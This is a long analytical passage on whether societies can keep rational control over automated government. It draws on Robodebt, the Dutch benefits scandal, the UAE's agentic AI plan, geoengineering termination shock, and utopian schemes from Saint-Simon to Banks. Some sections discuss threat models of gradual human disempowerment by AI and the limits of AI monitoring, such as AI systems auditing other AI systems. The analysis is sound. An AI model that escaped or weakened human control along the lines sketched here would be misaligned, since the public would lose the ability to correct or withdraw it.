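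This averaging went wrong for anyone with irregular work. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then lose her job, claim benefits for the other half and truthfully report no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program calculates that she earned A$13,000 while on benefits and didn't report it. To disprove this, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

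The automation did the matching and averaging and sent out the notices, but people chose the method and removed most of the human checking. At its height, the scheme started roughly as many cases in a week as staff had previously handled in a year. The royal commission into the scheme found in its July 2023 report that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts to be raised in this way. Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 without being told that it needed new legislation. The law tied benefits to what people had actually earned each fortnight, so the law itself was not the problem.

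In a 2026 commentary on automated government, former officials Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say the scheme affected 433,000 people and involved A$1.7 billion in supposed debts. Mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Several safeguards did operate. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised how the scheme treated people, but left its legality unresolved. That year a member of the appeals tribunal also began ruling that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge these rulings in a higher court, where a judgment would have been public and binding, so individual claimants won while the scheme carried on. The scheme ended only after people with legal aid lawyers challenged it in the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019. That was about five years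 after the first legal warning and more than two and a half years after the first tribunal rulings.

The error in Robodebt was a matter of simple division, so people could understand it without knowing anything about machine learning. The case is evidence that a government can leave a mistake uncorrected when the people who understand it have no power over the scheme. It is much weaker evidence that automated decisions are beyond what people can assess.

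### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe this as a self-learning system accusing roughly 35,000 families. They also report that the state took more than 2,000 of these families' children into care. But they hold the program responsible for many things that people did.

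From 2013, the authority used a model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score. The model used nationality as an indicator, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful. Officials examined the applications with high scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no explanation of why the model had picked an application. This fits premise 3 better than Robodebt does, because the officials could not assess the judgement they were supposed to review.

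The model flagged applications, but officials stopped the payments and demanded money back, and they acted against some families without using a risk score. In 2014, a team that suspected fraud at one childminding agency stopped the benefits of more than 200 families. The tax authority also read the law as all or nothing, so parents who couldn't prove they had paid a small part of their own contribution might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself, whose members had demanded a crackdown on fraud a few years earlier.

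A fully transparent risk score would not have protected parents from the all-or-nothing rule. The National Ombudsman called for compensation for the families from the childminding agency in 2017, but little changed. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the case until the government could no longer contain it. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, more than six years after the families lost their benefits, and many victims waited years longer for compensation.

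### The Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, quotes him as promising "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the technology.

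By November the plan had a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, but most of the changes had not yet happened. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes the target as a move to models "supported by" agentic AI, which could include services where officials still make the decisions. The government also wants to halve the time its operations take and to launch Mira, an assistant for everyone who uses its services, in March 2027. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported on 27 November that the first 17 partners had joined FedAI.

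In October, Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, described the safeguards at a conference in Dubai. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and both people and AI systems audit the agents. The government has ruled out automating about 30 per cent of services because the consequences of mistakes would be too serious. Al Olama also called any decision that affects a person's livelihood a "red line". Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) quotes him saying this rule applies "especially at this point", so it may not be permanent.

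UAE ministers will also get advice from a Cabinet AI Advisor, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). It is made up of 32 assistants that analyse policies and laws and recommend what to do. Ministers still make the decisions, but they could come to approve the recommendations routinely, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry.

Soon after the April announcement, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh called the plan reckless. They argue that a caseworker's mistake usually harms one person, while an agent's mistake can harm thousands before anyone notices. Agents also act in long sequences, which makes errors hard to trace, and citizens may have to prove their innocence, as they did in Australia. They also object to judging ministries by their speed, because a minister who pauses a faulty agent would look slow.

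The control tower partly addresses the complaint about long sequences, since a log can show what an agent did and when, but it leaves open who reads the log. If AI systems do most of the auditing, people will need some way to tell when those systems fail, the same problem Bainbridge raised about alarms.

The red line depends on the government judging correctly which decisions affect livelihoods. Gulf News gives some document renewals as an example of a low-risk service, and reports that early agents already work on tax audits. But Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses his legal status because a program can't read his employer's paperwork. His livelihood depends on a renewal that the ministry considers routine.

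Other observers are more hopeful but want stronger controls. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, the technology executive Mohamed Roushdy thinks the 50 per cent target is achievable if it includes services that AI merely assists. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, wants the government to specify which decisions need human review and to keep auditing the models after launch. Aben Pagar, a risk consultant, thinks such rules in the Gulf states are often stronger on paper than in daily practice. In Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, he says people must be able to challenge decisions where necessary and each system needs a named owner. None of the strategy's targets listed by WAM concerns appeals.

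### Control without detailed understanding

People already control many things that they don't understand in detail. A town council can control its water company even if no councillor knows how chlorination works. Inspectors test the water, customers appeal against wrong bills, and courts make the company pay if it poisons someone. The council can also give the contract to another company. These tools depend on results, so they should work even on a program whose decisions nobody can follow. Green similarly recommends that an agency justify a program in writing, with evidence that any human review of it will work, and get public approval before using it.

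This is a good reply to premise 3, and the two scandals partly support it. Courts, ombudsmen and journalists eventually established what had happened, and both governments changed course. But correction took years, and each tool had a weakness. The Australian appeals corrected individual debts but did not change the rule that produced them. A stricter law could have required the government either to challenge the tribunal's rulings within a few months or to stop averaging.

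Liability works only if the people who can change the system bear the cost. Taxpayers paid most of the compensation in both countries, so ministers and senior officials had less to fear than a company director might. Dismissal by voters is also an imprecise penalty, because they judge a government on everything it does. Two months after the Dutch cabinet resigned, the prime minister's party came first in the general election.

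Audits need evidence that doesn't come from the system being audited. In Australia, people had old payslips and bank statements that a judge could compare with the government's figures. The case for relying on audits is therefore strong for a single benefits program in a country with courts and a free press, but weaker for a system that runs most of an economy and produces most of that economy's records.

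### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control that don't require a person to approve each decision. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

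Robodebt did not track the most important fact, how much someone had earned in a particular fortnight. But it responded quite well to the government's wish to save money, so whether it met the tracking condition depends on which reasons count as relevant. Tracing is harder to assess. Some officials understood the averaging and knew of the legal doubts, but it took a royal commission to establish who had known what, and several of those involved denied responsibility.

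The Dutch model failed the tracking condition by treating nationality as a sign of fraud. The all-or-nothing rule also failed it, by treating a parent who had lost a receipt the same as a cheat. Better software would not have changed that rule. Responsibility was also divided. The people who built the model didn't demand repayments, and the officials who examined the flagged files didn't know why the model had flagged them, so it would have been hard to find anyone who understood the whole process.

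It's too early to say whether the Emirates' agents will track the right reasons, because most of them aren't in use yet. Logging every action should help with tracing, but a log shows which agent acted, and tracing requires a person who understands the system. A speaker at the Dubai conference said that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm it does. Gulf News attributes the remark to Al Olama, while WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes it to Gabon's digital minister, so it may not be the Emirates' policy. Even if it is, making an institution responsible doesn't by itself meet the tracing requirement, though Pagar's named owners would come closer.

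A government could meet both conditions while its people still lacked rational control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether a responsible human controls a system, and that human might be a general or an unelected minister. In the Emirates, only half the members of the federal legislature are elected, and its role is mainly advisory. If the agents there tracked their ministers' reasons perfectly, and every decision could be traced to a named official, the ministers would have meaningful control over the agents, but the public would have no more say over the ministers than before.

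## Whether delegation can be taken back

If the public in the Emirates won power over its ministers, it could vote to remove their AI agents. The vote would achieve little if nobody else could do the agents' work. According to premise 4 of the argument against automated government, people will come to depend on a system so heavily that withdrawing from it would be too disruptive.

Dependence in this sense means that a system becomes more expensive to withdraw the more it is used. Suppose a town lets a program run its water supply, and the program's mistakes cost £10 million a year. If switching back to human operators would cost £5 million, the town should do it at once. If switching back would cost £200 million after twenty years, the town would need another twenty years to recover the money, and the council might reasonably put up with the mistakes even though it had the same legal power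 over the program as before.

If a town council lets a program run its water pumps, taking back control could become harder over time. The engineers who used to run the pumps may retire without anyone training replacements. The council may scrap the manual controls, and the firm that made them may close. If neighbouring towns keep the program, factories may move there for cheaper water. The company that maintains the program may employ 500 local people, who would vote against getting rid of it.

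These problems need different remedies. Regular practice at running the pumps by hand would preserve skills, but it wouldn't stop the factories from leaving. Klarna could hire people to replace its AI assistant partly because other companies still employed customer-service staff. If every company had automated at the same time, Klarna would have had to train new staff from scratch.

Dependence doesn't always mean a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, point out that people who delegate may still have effective decision rights, alternatives, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a city that depends on its sewers can still replace the company that runs them.

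### "The Machine Stops"

E. M. Forster imagined an extreme case in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops". People live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine brings them food, medicine, music and conversation at the touch of a button. The people who understood the whole Machine died long ago, and their successors have each learned only part of the instructions they left. The authorities later abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface.

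In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", a Mending Apparatus repairs the Machine that people depend on. When the music starts to sound wrong and beds fail to appear, people complain, and they learn that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. They get used to each fault until the Machine stops and they die.

The authorities in the Machine's world kill babies who look too strong, and they threaten a man called Kuno with expulsion to the surface after he goes there without permission. But kinder authorities would not have saved anyone when the Machine stopped, because people could neither repair it nor live without it.

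Forster assumes that a whole civilisation would let its skills and alternatives disappear, but a defence of premise 4 has to show that this would happen. He also leaves some hope for humanity, since Kuno has seen people living on the surface who never depended on the Machine.

### Cooling the planet with a feedback controller

People can also become dependent on a system while keeping all their skills. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release particles, or gases that form them, high in the atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight. Volcanoes can have a similar effect. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C over the next two years, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026).

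In many computer simulations of this idea, an automatic feedback controller sets how much gas to release. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) describes a widely used version. Researchers choose targets for the planet's average temperature and for the temperature differences between the northern and southern hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. The model releases sulphur dioxide about 21.5 km up at four latitudes, 15 and 30 degrees north and south. At the end of each simulated year, the controller compares the temperatures with the targets and sets the four release rates for the following year. If the north has become too warm compared with the south, for example, it can release more gas at the northern sites. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) suggests that in the real world, satellites could measure the temperatures and the haze of particles.

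In simulations available from the Earth System Grid, an archive of climate data, the controller held all three features at their 2020 levels until 2099 despite very high emissions. But Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017) found in *First simulations of designing stratospheric sulfate aerosol geoengineering* that it cooled summers too much and winters too little, and weakened the water cycle. They had given it targets only for annual temperatures, not for seasons or rain.

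A committee could do the controller's job, since the rates change only once a year. People who distrusted the controller could therefore replace it and keep the cooling, which would be much harder to give up.

### What would happen if the cooling stopped

The particles fall out of the stratosphere within one to two years, while carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Hartzmark and Shue call the warming that the particles hide an "ecological debt". They use a simple formula for the temperature the planet would reach without the cooling:

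T = 2.3 × log₂(S/280)

Here S is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), and T is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius. At 427 ppm, roughly today's level, the formula gives 1.4 °C. If a controller held warming at 1.5 °C, the debt would be 0.8 °C at 560 ppm and about 2 °C at 800 ppm. People would feel the same average temperature while the warming they would face if the controller stopped kept increasing.

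If the releases stopped suddenly, the planet would warm quickly towards the temperature it would have reached without them. Researchers call this termination shock. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, report that in climate models, about half of the eventual warming from a sudden change arrives within a decade, so suddenly ending 2 °C of cooling might bring roughly 1 °C of warming in that time. McCusker (2014) cites earlier studies that found rates of 1 °C a decade or more. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites an estimate of up to 20 times the present rate. For comparison, Parker and Irvine put the fastest warming in a very high emissions scenario without any cooling at about 0.5 °C a decade.

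These figures come from models, but there are partial precedents. *Major volcanic eruptions episodically disrupted the continuity of polar warming* points out that warming resumed quickly after Pinatubo's particles cleared. *Abrupt reduction in shipping emission as an inadvertent geoengineering termination shock* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats a sharp cut in pollution from ships as an accidental termination shock.

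Parker and Irvine argue that people could probably avoid a termination shock. It would happen only if the cooling was large, stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months. Governments could safely stop a programme that cooled the planet by a few tenths of a degree. They could phase out a larger one, which would take 50 years for each degree of cooling if they limited the extra warming to 0.2 °C a decade.

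A month after an accident, 92 per cent of the particles would still be in place, and the oceans would take time to warm, so operators would have several months to restart. If a few countries kept spare aircraft, Parker and Irvine think the cooling could survive almost anything short of a global catastrophe. On their figures, the United States or China could pay for it alone with less than 1 per cent of its national income, even after losing 70 per cent of that income.

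This is a good answer to the fear of an accidental stop, but premise 4 concerns people who want to stop. Parker and Irvine accept that preventing an accidental stop can conflict with allowing a deliberate one. If several countries can each maintain the cooling, none of them can end it alone. The spare aircraft that protect everyone from a shock would also make it harder for farmers who blamed the programme for a drought to stop it. They might be unable to, especially if they were poor and had little political influence.

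A gradual exit could also take several generations. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) models a simple case in which warming slows steadily until temperatures peak, then temperatures fall at the same pace as they rose. If the planet is warming at a rate R when geoengineering starts, the average rate on the way to the peak is R/2. The rise takes half of the total duration D, so the warming offset at the peak is (R/2) × (D/2) = RD/4. If R is 0.25 °C a decade, offsetting a peak of 0.5 °C would take 80 years of geoengineering, and offsetting 1 °C would take 160. Both figures assume that people eventually remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

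The cooling might also weaken efforts to make it unnecessary. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, it lowers the price of carbon and so reduces the reward for inventing ways to remove carbon dioxide. Once the cooling starts, there is less research on removal than there would have been without it, until the carbon dioxide concentration reaches 706 ppm. Even before the cooling starts, the expectation of it raises the present value of fossil fuel companies by 6.5 per cent, so their shareholders would have a reason to support it.

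Even so, Hartzmark and Shue find that people are better off with the cooling under a range of assumptions. Their main calculation includes a 0.5 per cent chance each year that it stops suddenly and never restarts, or about one in three over 80 years. People can be worse off with the cooling if a sudden stop is much more likely and does serious damage at moderate concentrations of carbon dioxide. The parameters are very uncertain, but people could knowingly accept a dependence that will be harmful to end if they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm.

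### Gradual disempowerment

Societies could also become dependent without anyone choosing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could slowly lose influence even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its owner asked. Their reasoning has four main steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people in order to function.
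2. Competition pushes companies and governments to use machines wherever machines do the work better or more cheaply.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose the influence that came from being needed.
4. Losing influence in one part of society makes it harder to keep in the others.

Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If machines did most of the work, people would earn less in wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. People might lose skills even before machines could replace them, because few students would spend years training for a job they expected to disappear.

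Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Rulers have to consider that soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines could remove both the need for taxpayers and the risk of refusal. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in that position to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

Culture has also depended on people to spread it. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it even if no person believed it.

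The fourth step makes the problem harder to fix. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. The payments replace people's wages, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government cut the payments, they couldn't threaten to strike.

Reasonable evidence supports the first step. Economies have needed workers, and historians have linked the growth of political rights to governments' need for taxes and soldiers. But Norway is an exception to the comparison with oil states. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so needing taxpayers may matter more for creating a democracy than for keeping it. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

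No country has ever been able to run with almost no human labour, so the later steps of the argument are largely conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues don't show that machines will replace nearly everyone, that governments would then stop listening to people, or that people could never recover their influence. They think people can still intervene, for example by taxing AI revenue or requiring human oversight of important decisions. But they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

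*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower mechanism that needs fewer assumptions. As AI systems produce work that people struggle to check, institutions may turn to AI auditors. They would then depend on AI both to do the work and to assess it. The paper suggests that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important roles. But an agency could do so safely only if someone else could take over.

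### Jedlička on resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, they treat people as onlookers and leave out conflict, resistance and changes in how people understand what is happening. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, even if its finances are sound. Similarly, if enough people believed that AI was about to take their jobs, they might force governments to restrict it long before it could take them.

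He gives historical examples of resistance, including English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. But he accepts that these revolts often had only short-lived effects, so they are weaker evidence that resistance to a new technology will succeed than that it will occur. Hollywood writers had more success in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI.

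Kulveit and colleagues could point out that the writers succeeded because the studios still needed them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. People have the most power to resist while employers need workers and governments need soldiers, but they may not see much reason to resist until later. Jedlička's argument is strongest if fear of AI spreads faster than its use.

He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds. One that came to regret its choices might be able to learn from another that had kept more human staff. The difference could also put pressure on the slower adopters, as happened to the town whose neighbours had cheaper water.

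Jedlička accepts that resistance may fail and that humanity could lose control permanently. He thinks people whose income depends on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. His critique is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but it doesn't show that society could regain control afterwards.

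### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. Companies may likewise take years to adopt AI even if its abilities improve quickly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

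Narayanan and Kapoor think people can remain in control during this time without checking every decision. Engineers can limit what a system can access, monitor it, and make it shut down if something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. For example, the relatively cautious Waymo outlasted the self-driving car programs of Uber and Cruise.

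Slow adoption gives people more time to notice problems, but it doesn't make a technology easy to give up. Electricity took decades to spread, and few people could now live without it. But a society can still control its electricity supply by closing power stations, breaking up companies or changing price rules. If AI develops in the same way, premise 4 could be true of AI in general while people kept control of each system that used it. This is much less likely if one system runs most of the economy, because no rival operator could take over.

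In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training amid calls for AI companies to pace development. Both had rivals that might have overtaken them, so the pauses count against the view that competition makes it impossible to stop. But pausing the training of a new model is very different from withdrawing one that hospitals, for example, may already rely on.

The companies also made these decisions themselves, so the pauses are better evidence of their control over their models than of the public's control over the companies. Jedlička expects reactions like the calls for a slower pace, but those calls would be less necessary if each company could easily slow down alone. A better test of premise 4 would be whether a ministry in the Emirates could return a service to human officials after AI agents had run it for ten years.

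### When it is rational to bind oneself

It can be rational for people to limit their own later choices by making a decision hard to reverse. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) with a story from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

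Constitutions can work in a similar way. A majority might protect the right to a fair trial because it knows it could panic after a terrorist attack. Voters could bind themselves to an automated system for a similar reason. If they feared that politicians would stop cooling the planet to save money before an election, they might require the system to ignore any order to stop until a second vote a year later.

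Elster became more sceptical of this comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), because the people who write a constitution often want to bind others, whereas Ulysses chose to bind himself. A constitution also binds later generations, and nobody alive today voted for the American one. Thomas Jefferson had raised this problem in 1789, when he wrote that the earth belonged to the living and proposed that every constitution should expire after 19 years.

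Self-binding is therefore easier to defend when later generations can undo it. Ulysses knew what danger he faced, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed it. A rule that people can change after a longer debate gives them time to recover from a panic. Amending the American constitution normally requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which is difficult but doesn't get harder each time someone relies on the constitution. Lock-in, by contrast, can happen without anyone choosing it, and escaping it may get harder with every year of use.

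A constitution can also lock people in if those who benefit from a rule can veto any change to it. No American state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, so Wyoming can keep the same number of senators as California unless it agrees to a change. An automated system would create a similar problem if people needed its approval, or that of the company that owned it, to replace it.

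Countries that cooled the planet with reflective particles could try to bind themselves without creating lock-in. Their treaty could forbid a sudden stop but let a majority begin a gradual phase-out at any time, and let any country harmed by the cooling demand a vote. It could also make members pay for carbon removal from the start and keep people trained to run the programme without the controller. But if the particles were offsetting 1 °C of warming, a phase-out at 0.2 °C a decade would take fifty years. Many of the people who voted for the phase-out would die before it ended, and their successors would have to keep choosing to continue it.

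## Utopian plans for automatic administration and the people who run them

The members of such a treaty would write their own rules and could change them. Plans for running society automatically have usually given that power to far fewer people. Writers made such plans long before computers existed, often hoping that administration would replace politics and its quarrels. To judge any of these plans, we need to know who would set its goals and who could change them.

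### Saint-Simon, Owen and Engels

Henri de Saint-Simon, a French aristocrat who lived through the Revolution, wanted people who understood science and industry to lead society. In an early plan, anyone could help elect 21 scientists and artists to lead humanity by subscribing to a fund at Isaac Newton's tomb. According to the encyclopaedia article *Utopian Analysis and Design*, he later ranked industrial chiefs at least as high as scientists. By 1816 he was calling politics the science of production. In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Engels credits him with the idea that political rule over people would turn into "an administration of things".

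The subscribers in the early plan could at least have chosen different leaders next time. But if politics is a science, its questions have correct answers, and it's hard to see why people should vote on them.

Robert Owen put some of his ideas into practice at New Lanark in Scotland, where he managed a cotton mill from 1800 to 1829 in a community that grew to 2,500 people. According to Engels, Owen's workers worked ten and a half hours a day, while his competitors' workers worked thirteen or fourteen. Owen opened a school for infants, and he paid full wages when a crisis in the cotton trade stopped work for four months. The business still more than doubled in value. Yet Owen was a real example of something like Pettit's kindly master, and he recognized this himself when he said of his workers, "The people were slaves at my mercy."

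Engels admired both men but thought they had invented their systems out of their own heads. In his own account, workers take over the state and use it to turn the means of production into common property. Once there are no classes, nobody needs a state to hold anyone down, and Engels expects it to die out as "the administration of things" replaces the government of persons. He describes something very close to rational control over society, in which people plan production around the needs of the community and of each individual, and their actions mostly have the results they intend.

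The weak point is the assumption that serious conflict will end once classes disappear. People who own a river in common can still want different things from it. Engels doesn't explain here how they would decide, or how the losers could reopen the question. In his 1872 essay "On Authority", he said workers in a cotton mill could settle their hours by a vote, but everyone would then have to obey the result. He thought the machinery of a big factory was more despotic than small capitalists had ever been. If so, administering things also means giving orders to the people who work with them.

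Most utopias have had an elite of some kind. *Utopian Analysis and Design* quotes the historian Crane Brinton's explanation that if things are bad and won't improve by themselves, someone must make a plan, which seems to call for a few people who can think in ways that the many cannot. Widmer, in *Utopia and Liberty*, reports that in 1950 the anarchist Marie Louise Berneri surveyed the ideal societies in literature and judged most of them authoritarian.

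### Wells's samurai and the American technocrats

Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, the most popular American utopia of the nineteenth century, imagines the United States in the year 2000 as a single giant company. Everyone gets an equal share of what it produces, on a sort of credit card. Workers serve in an industrial army until they are 45. Only people who have left the army can vote, because Bellamy feared that letting workers elect their commanders would ruin discipline. William Morris disliked this centralised control so much that he wrote his own utopia, *News from Nowhere*, which has no central government.

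In H. G. Wells's *A Modern Utopia* (1905), an elite order called the samurai runs a world state that keeps a card index of everyone on Earth in a vast complex near Paris and identifies them by thumbprint. Any reasonably healthy and intelligent adult over 25 can join the order by passing certain tests and following a strict Rule, which bans alcohol and tobacco and requires a week alone in the wilderness every year. Membership is not hereditary, but only samurai can vote. Wells reserves at least a tenth of the seats in the highest assembly for outsiders, on the theory that good government needs some of the wisdom that comes from sin.

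The samurai set the goals, and anyone who disagrees can try to join them. But they must accept the Rule to join, so people who object to the Rule itself have the least chance of changing it.

Technocracy means government by technical experts, or by procedures they design, rather than by political decision. It was also the name of an American movement that became famous in the winter of 1932–33, when roughly a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Its leader, Howard Scott, thought prices were a hopeless way to run an industrial economy and that engineers should measure production in units of energy instead.

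The movement's *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), mostly the work of the geophysicist M. King Hubbert, proposes giving every adult an equal allowance of energy certificates, which nobody could save or give away. Engineers would use the record of what people bought to decide how much of each product to make.

Consumers would therefore have some influence over production. But an energy account only shows how much energy something takes. If a hospital and a stadium need the same amount, the account gives no reason to build one before the other. Choosing between them is an economic question in Weber's sense, because it means comparing ends. Under the plan, such questions would go to about a hundred heads of departments, who would choose a Continental Director from among themselves. Only they could remove him, by a two-thirds vote, and the public would have no vote.

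The movement split in early 1933 and lost most of its support, partly because reporters found that Scott had exaggerated his engineering credentials. The episode is evidence that rule by engineers can appeal to people in a crisis, but because no government tried the plan, it provides no evidence of how well engineers would rule.

### Skinner's planners

The psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a community of about a thousand people. Its founder, Frazier, uses rewards and careful upbringing to make the members cooperative and content. Six Planners govern, each for up to ten years, and ordinary members don't vote. When a Planner leaves, the others choose a replacement from two candidates nominated by the Managers, who run the departments.

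A member who dislikes a rule may examine the evidence for it, argue with the Managers and appeal to the Planners, but she must not argue about it with the other members. Each member can therefore examine the reasons for the community's goals, which is more than many real governments offer. But members can't examine those reasons together, and rational control over society requires people to revise their goals jointly.

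Frazier replies that nobody is free, because advertisers, politicians and priests already condition people, and he would rather leave the job to someone competent. *Utopian Analysis and Design* points out that the plan then depends on the designers staying morally better than the charlatans they replaced. Frazier himself is vain and calculating, and when a visitor notices, he shouts that he isn't a product of Walden Two. His reply also overlooks that advertisers, politicians and priests compete for influence, while the Planners have no rivals inside the community.

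In Walden Two, once the Planners have arranged the environment, members do what the plan requires without anyone ordering them to. The community is automatic in this respect, although it doesn't depend on computers.

### Brautigan's meadow and Banks's Culture

In his poem *All Watched over by Machines of Loving Grace*, Richard Brautigan imagines a meadow where animals and computers live together in "mutually programming harmony". Machines do the work and watch over everyone, while people return to nature. Brautigan published it in San Francisco in 1967 as the title poem of a book, and all 1,500 copies were free, according to the Brautigan Archives.

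Readers disagree about whether the poem is sincere. The paper *poetry and science fiction* interprets it as an ironic attack on the ecological utopias of the 1960s. Asides such as "right now, please!" could express longing or mock it. Either way, nobody in the poem decides anything. The word "mutually" suggests that people and animals might program the computers too, but by the last line only the machines are watching.

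Iain M. Banks described such a society in much more detail in his novels about the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people. Hugely intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and often its artificial worlds. Nobody has to work, and there are no laws. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* concludes that all power lies with the Minds.

Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* describes a more democratic system. Anyone may propose a referendum on any issue, and everyone it affects, human or machine, has one vote. Machines usually carry out the result, and the humans involved act mainly as liaison officers. Votes count for less on a starship, where the human passengers have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", although even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to them.

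Whether this is delegation depends on what would happen if people voted for something the Minds opposed. Banks doesn't say directly, but he does describe one serious disagreement, in which the ships and habitats voted separately on whether to go to war. The minority declared itself neutral and split away, and much of it never came back. So people in the Culture can leave, even in large groups, but that is different from being able to change its course. Leaving would also be much harder if no machines wanted to go, and individuals who renounce the Culture lose access to its technology.

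Banks's own standard was more demanding. He believed that a planned economy could work better than a market, but only if the mass of citizens took a decisive part in setting its goals and designing its plans. The Culture's referenda might give citizens that role in setting goals, but it is doubtful that they have it in designing plans, since other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for almost all of its history.

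### Boguslaw's new utopians

The sociologist Robert Boguslaw had worked for the System Development Corporation, which wrote software for American air defence. In *The New Utopians*, Boguslaw (1965) suggested that working engineers had become utopians without noticing, and compared the people who design large computer systems to utopian writers. Both imagine an orderly world in advance and are tempted to leave out whatever would spoil it. The older writers tried to fill their worlds with better people, but Boguslaw thought that the new utopians were trying to do without people because they regarded them as unreliable components.

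He described four ways to design a system. We can apply them to a program that pays benefits:

- **Formalist:** The designer lists every situation in advance and specifies a response to each. A claimant whose situation isn't on the list has a problem, like the families with graves under the reservoir.
- **Heuristic:** The designer supplies general principles, such as "avoid hardship", for situations that nobody foresaw. The system then has to judge what counts as hardship.
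- **Operating unit:** The designer starts with people or machines that have suitable characteristics and lets the system's behaviour follow from theirs. Skinner did this in *Walden Two*, where the members' characters do most of the governing.
- **Ad hoc:** The designer starts with the existing system and changes it a piece at a time. This causes less disruption, but after twenty years the office may have a system that nobody would have chosen.

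Boguslaw's most useful point is that designers have power because they decide which differences a system can register. If a benefits form only has boxes for "employed" and "unemployed", a woman who works three days one week and none the next cannot describe her work accurately, and she may lose money although no official refused her anything. Boguslaw argued that this gives designers great power over people without formal authority or weapons. He adopted the sociologist Robert Bierstedt's definition of force as reducing the alternatives open to someone. On this definition, the computer's circuits, the programming language and the program can all be instruments of force.

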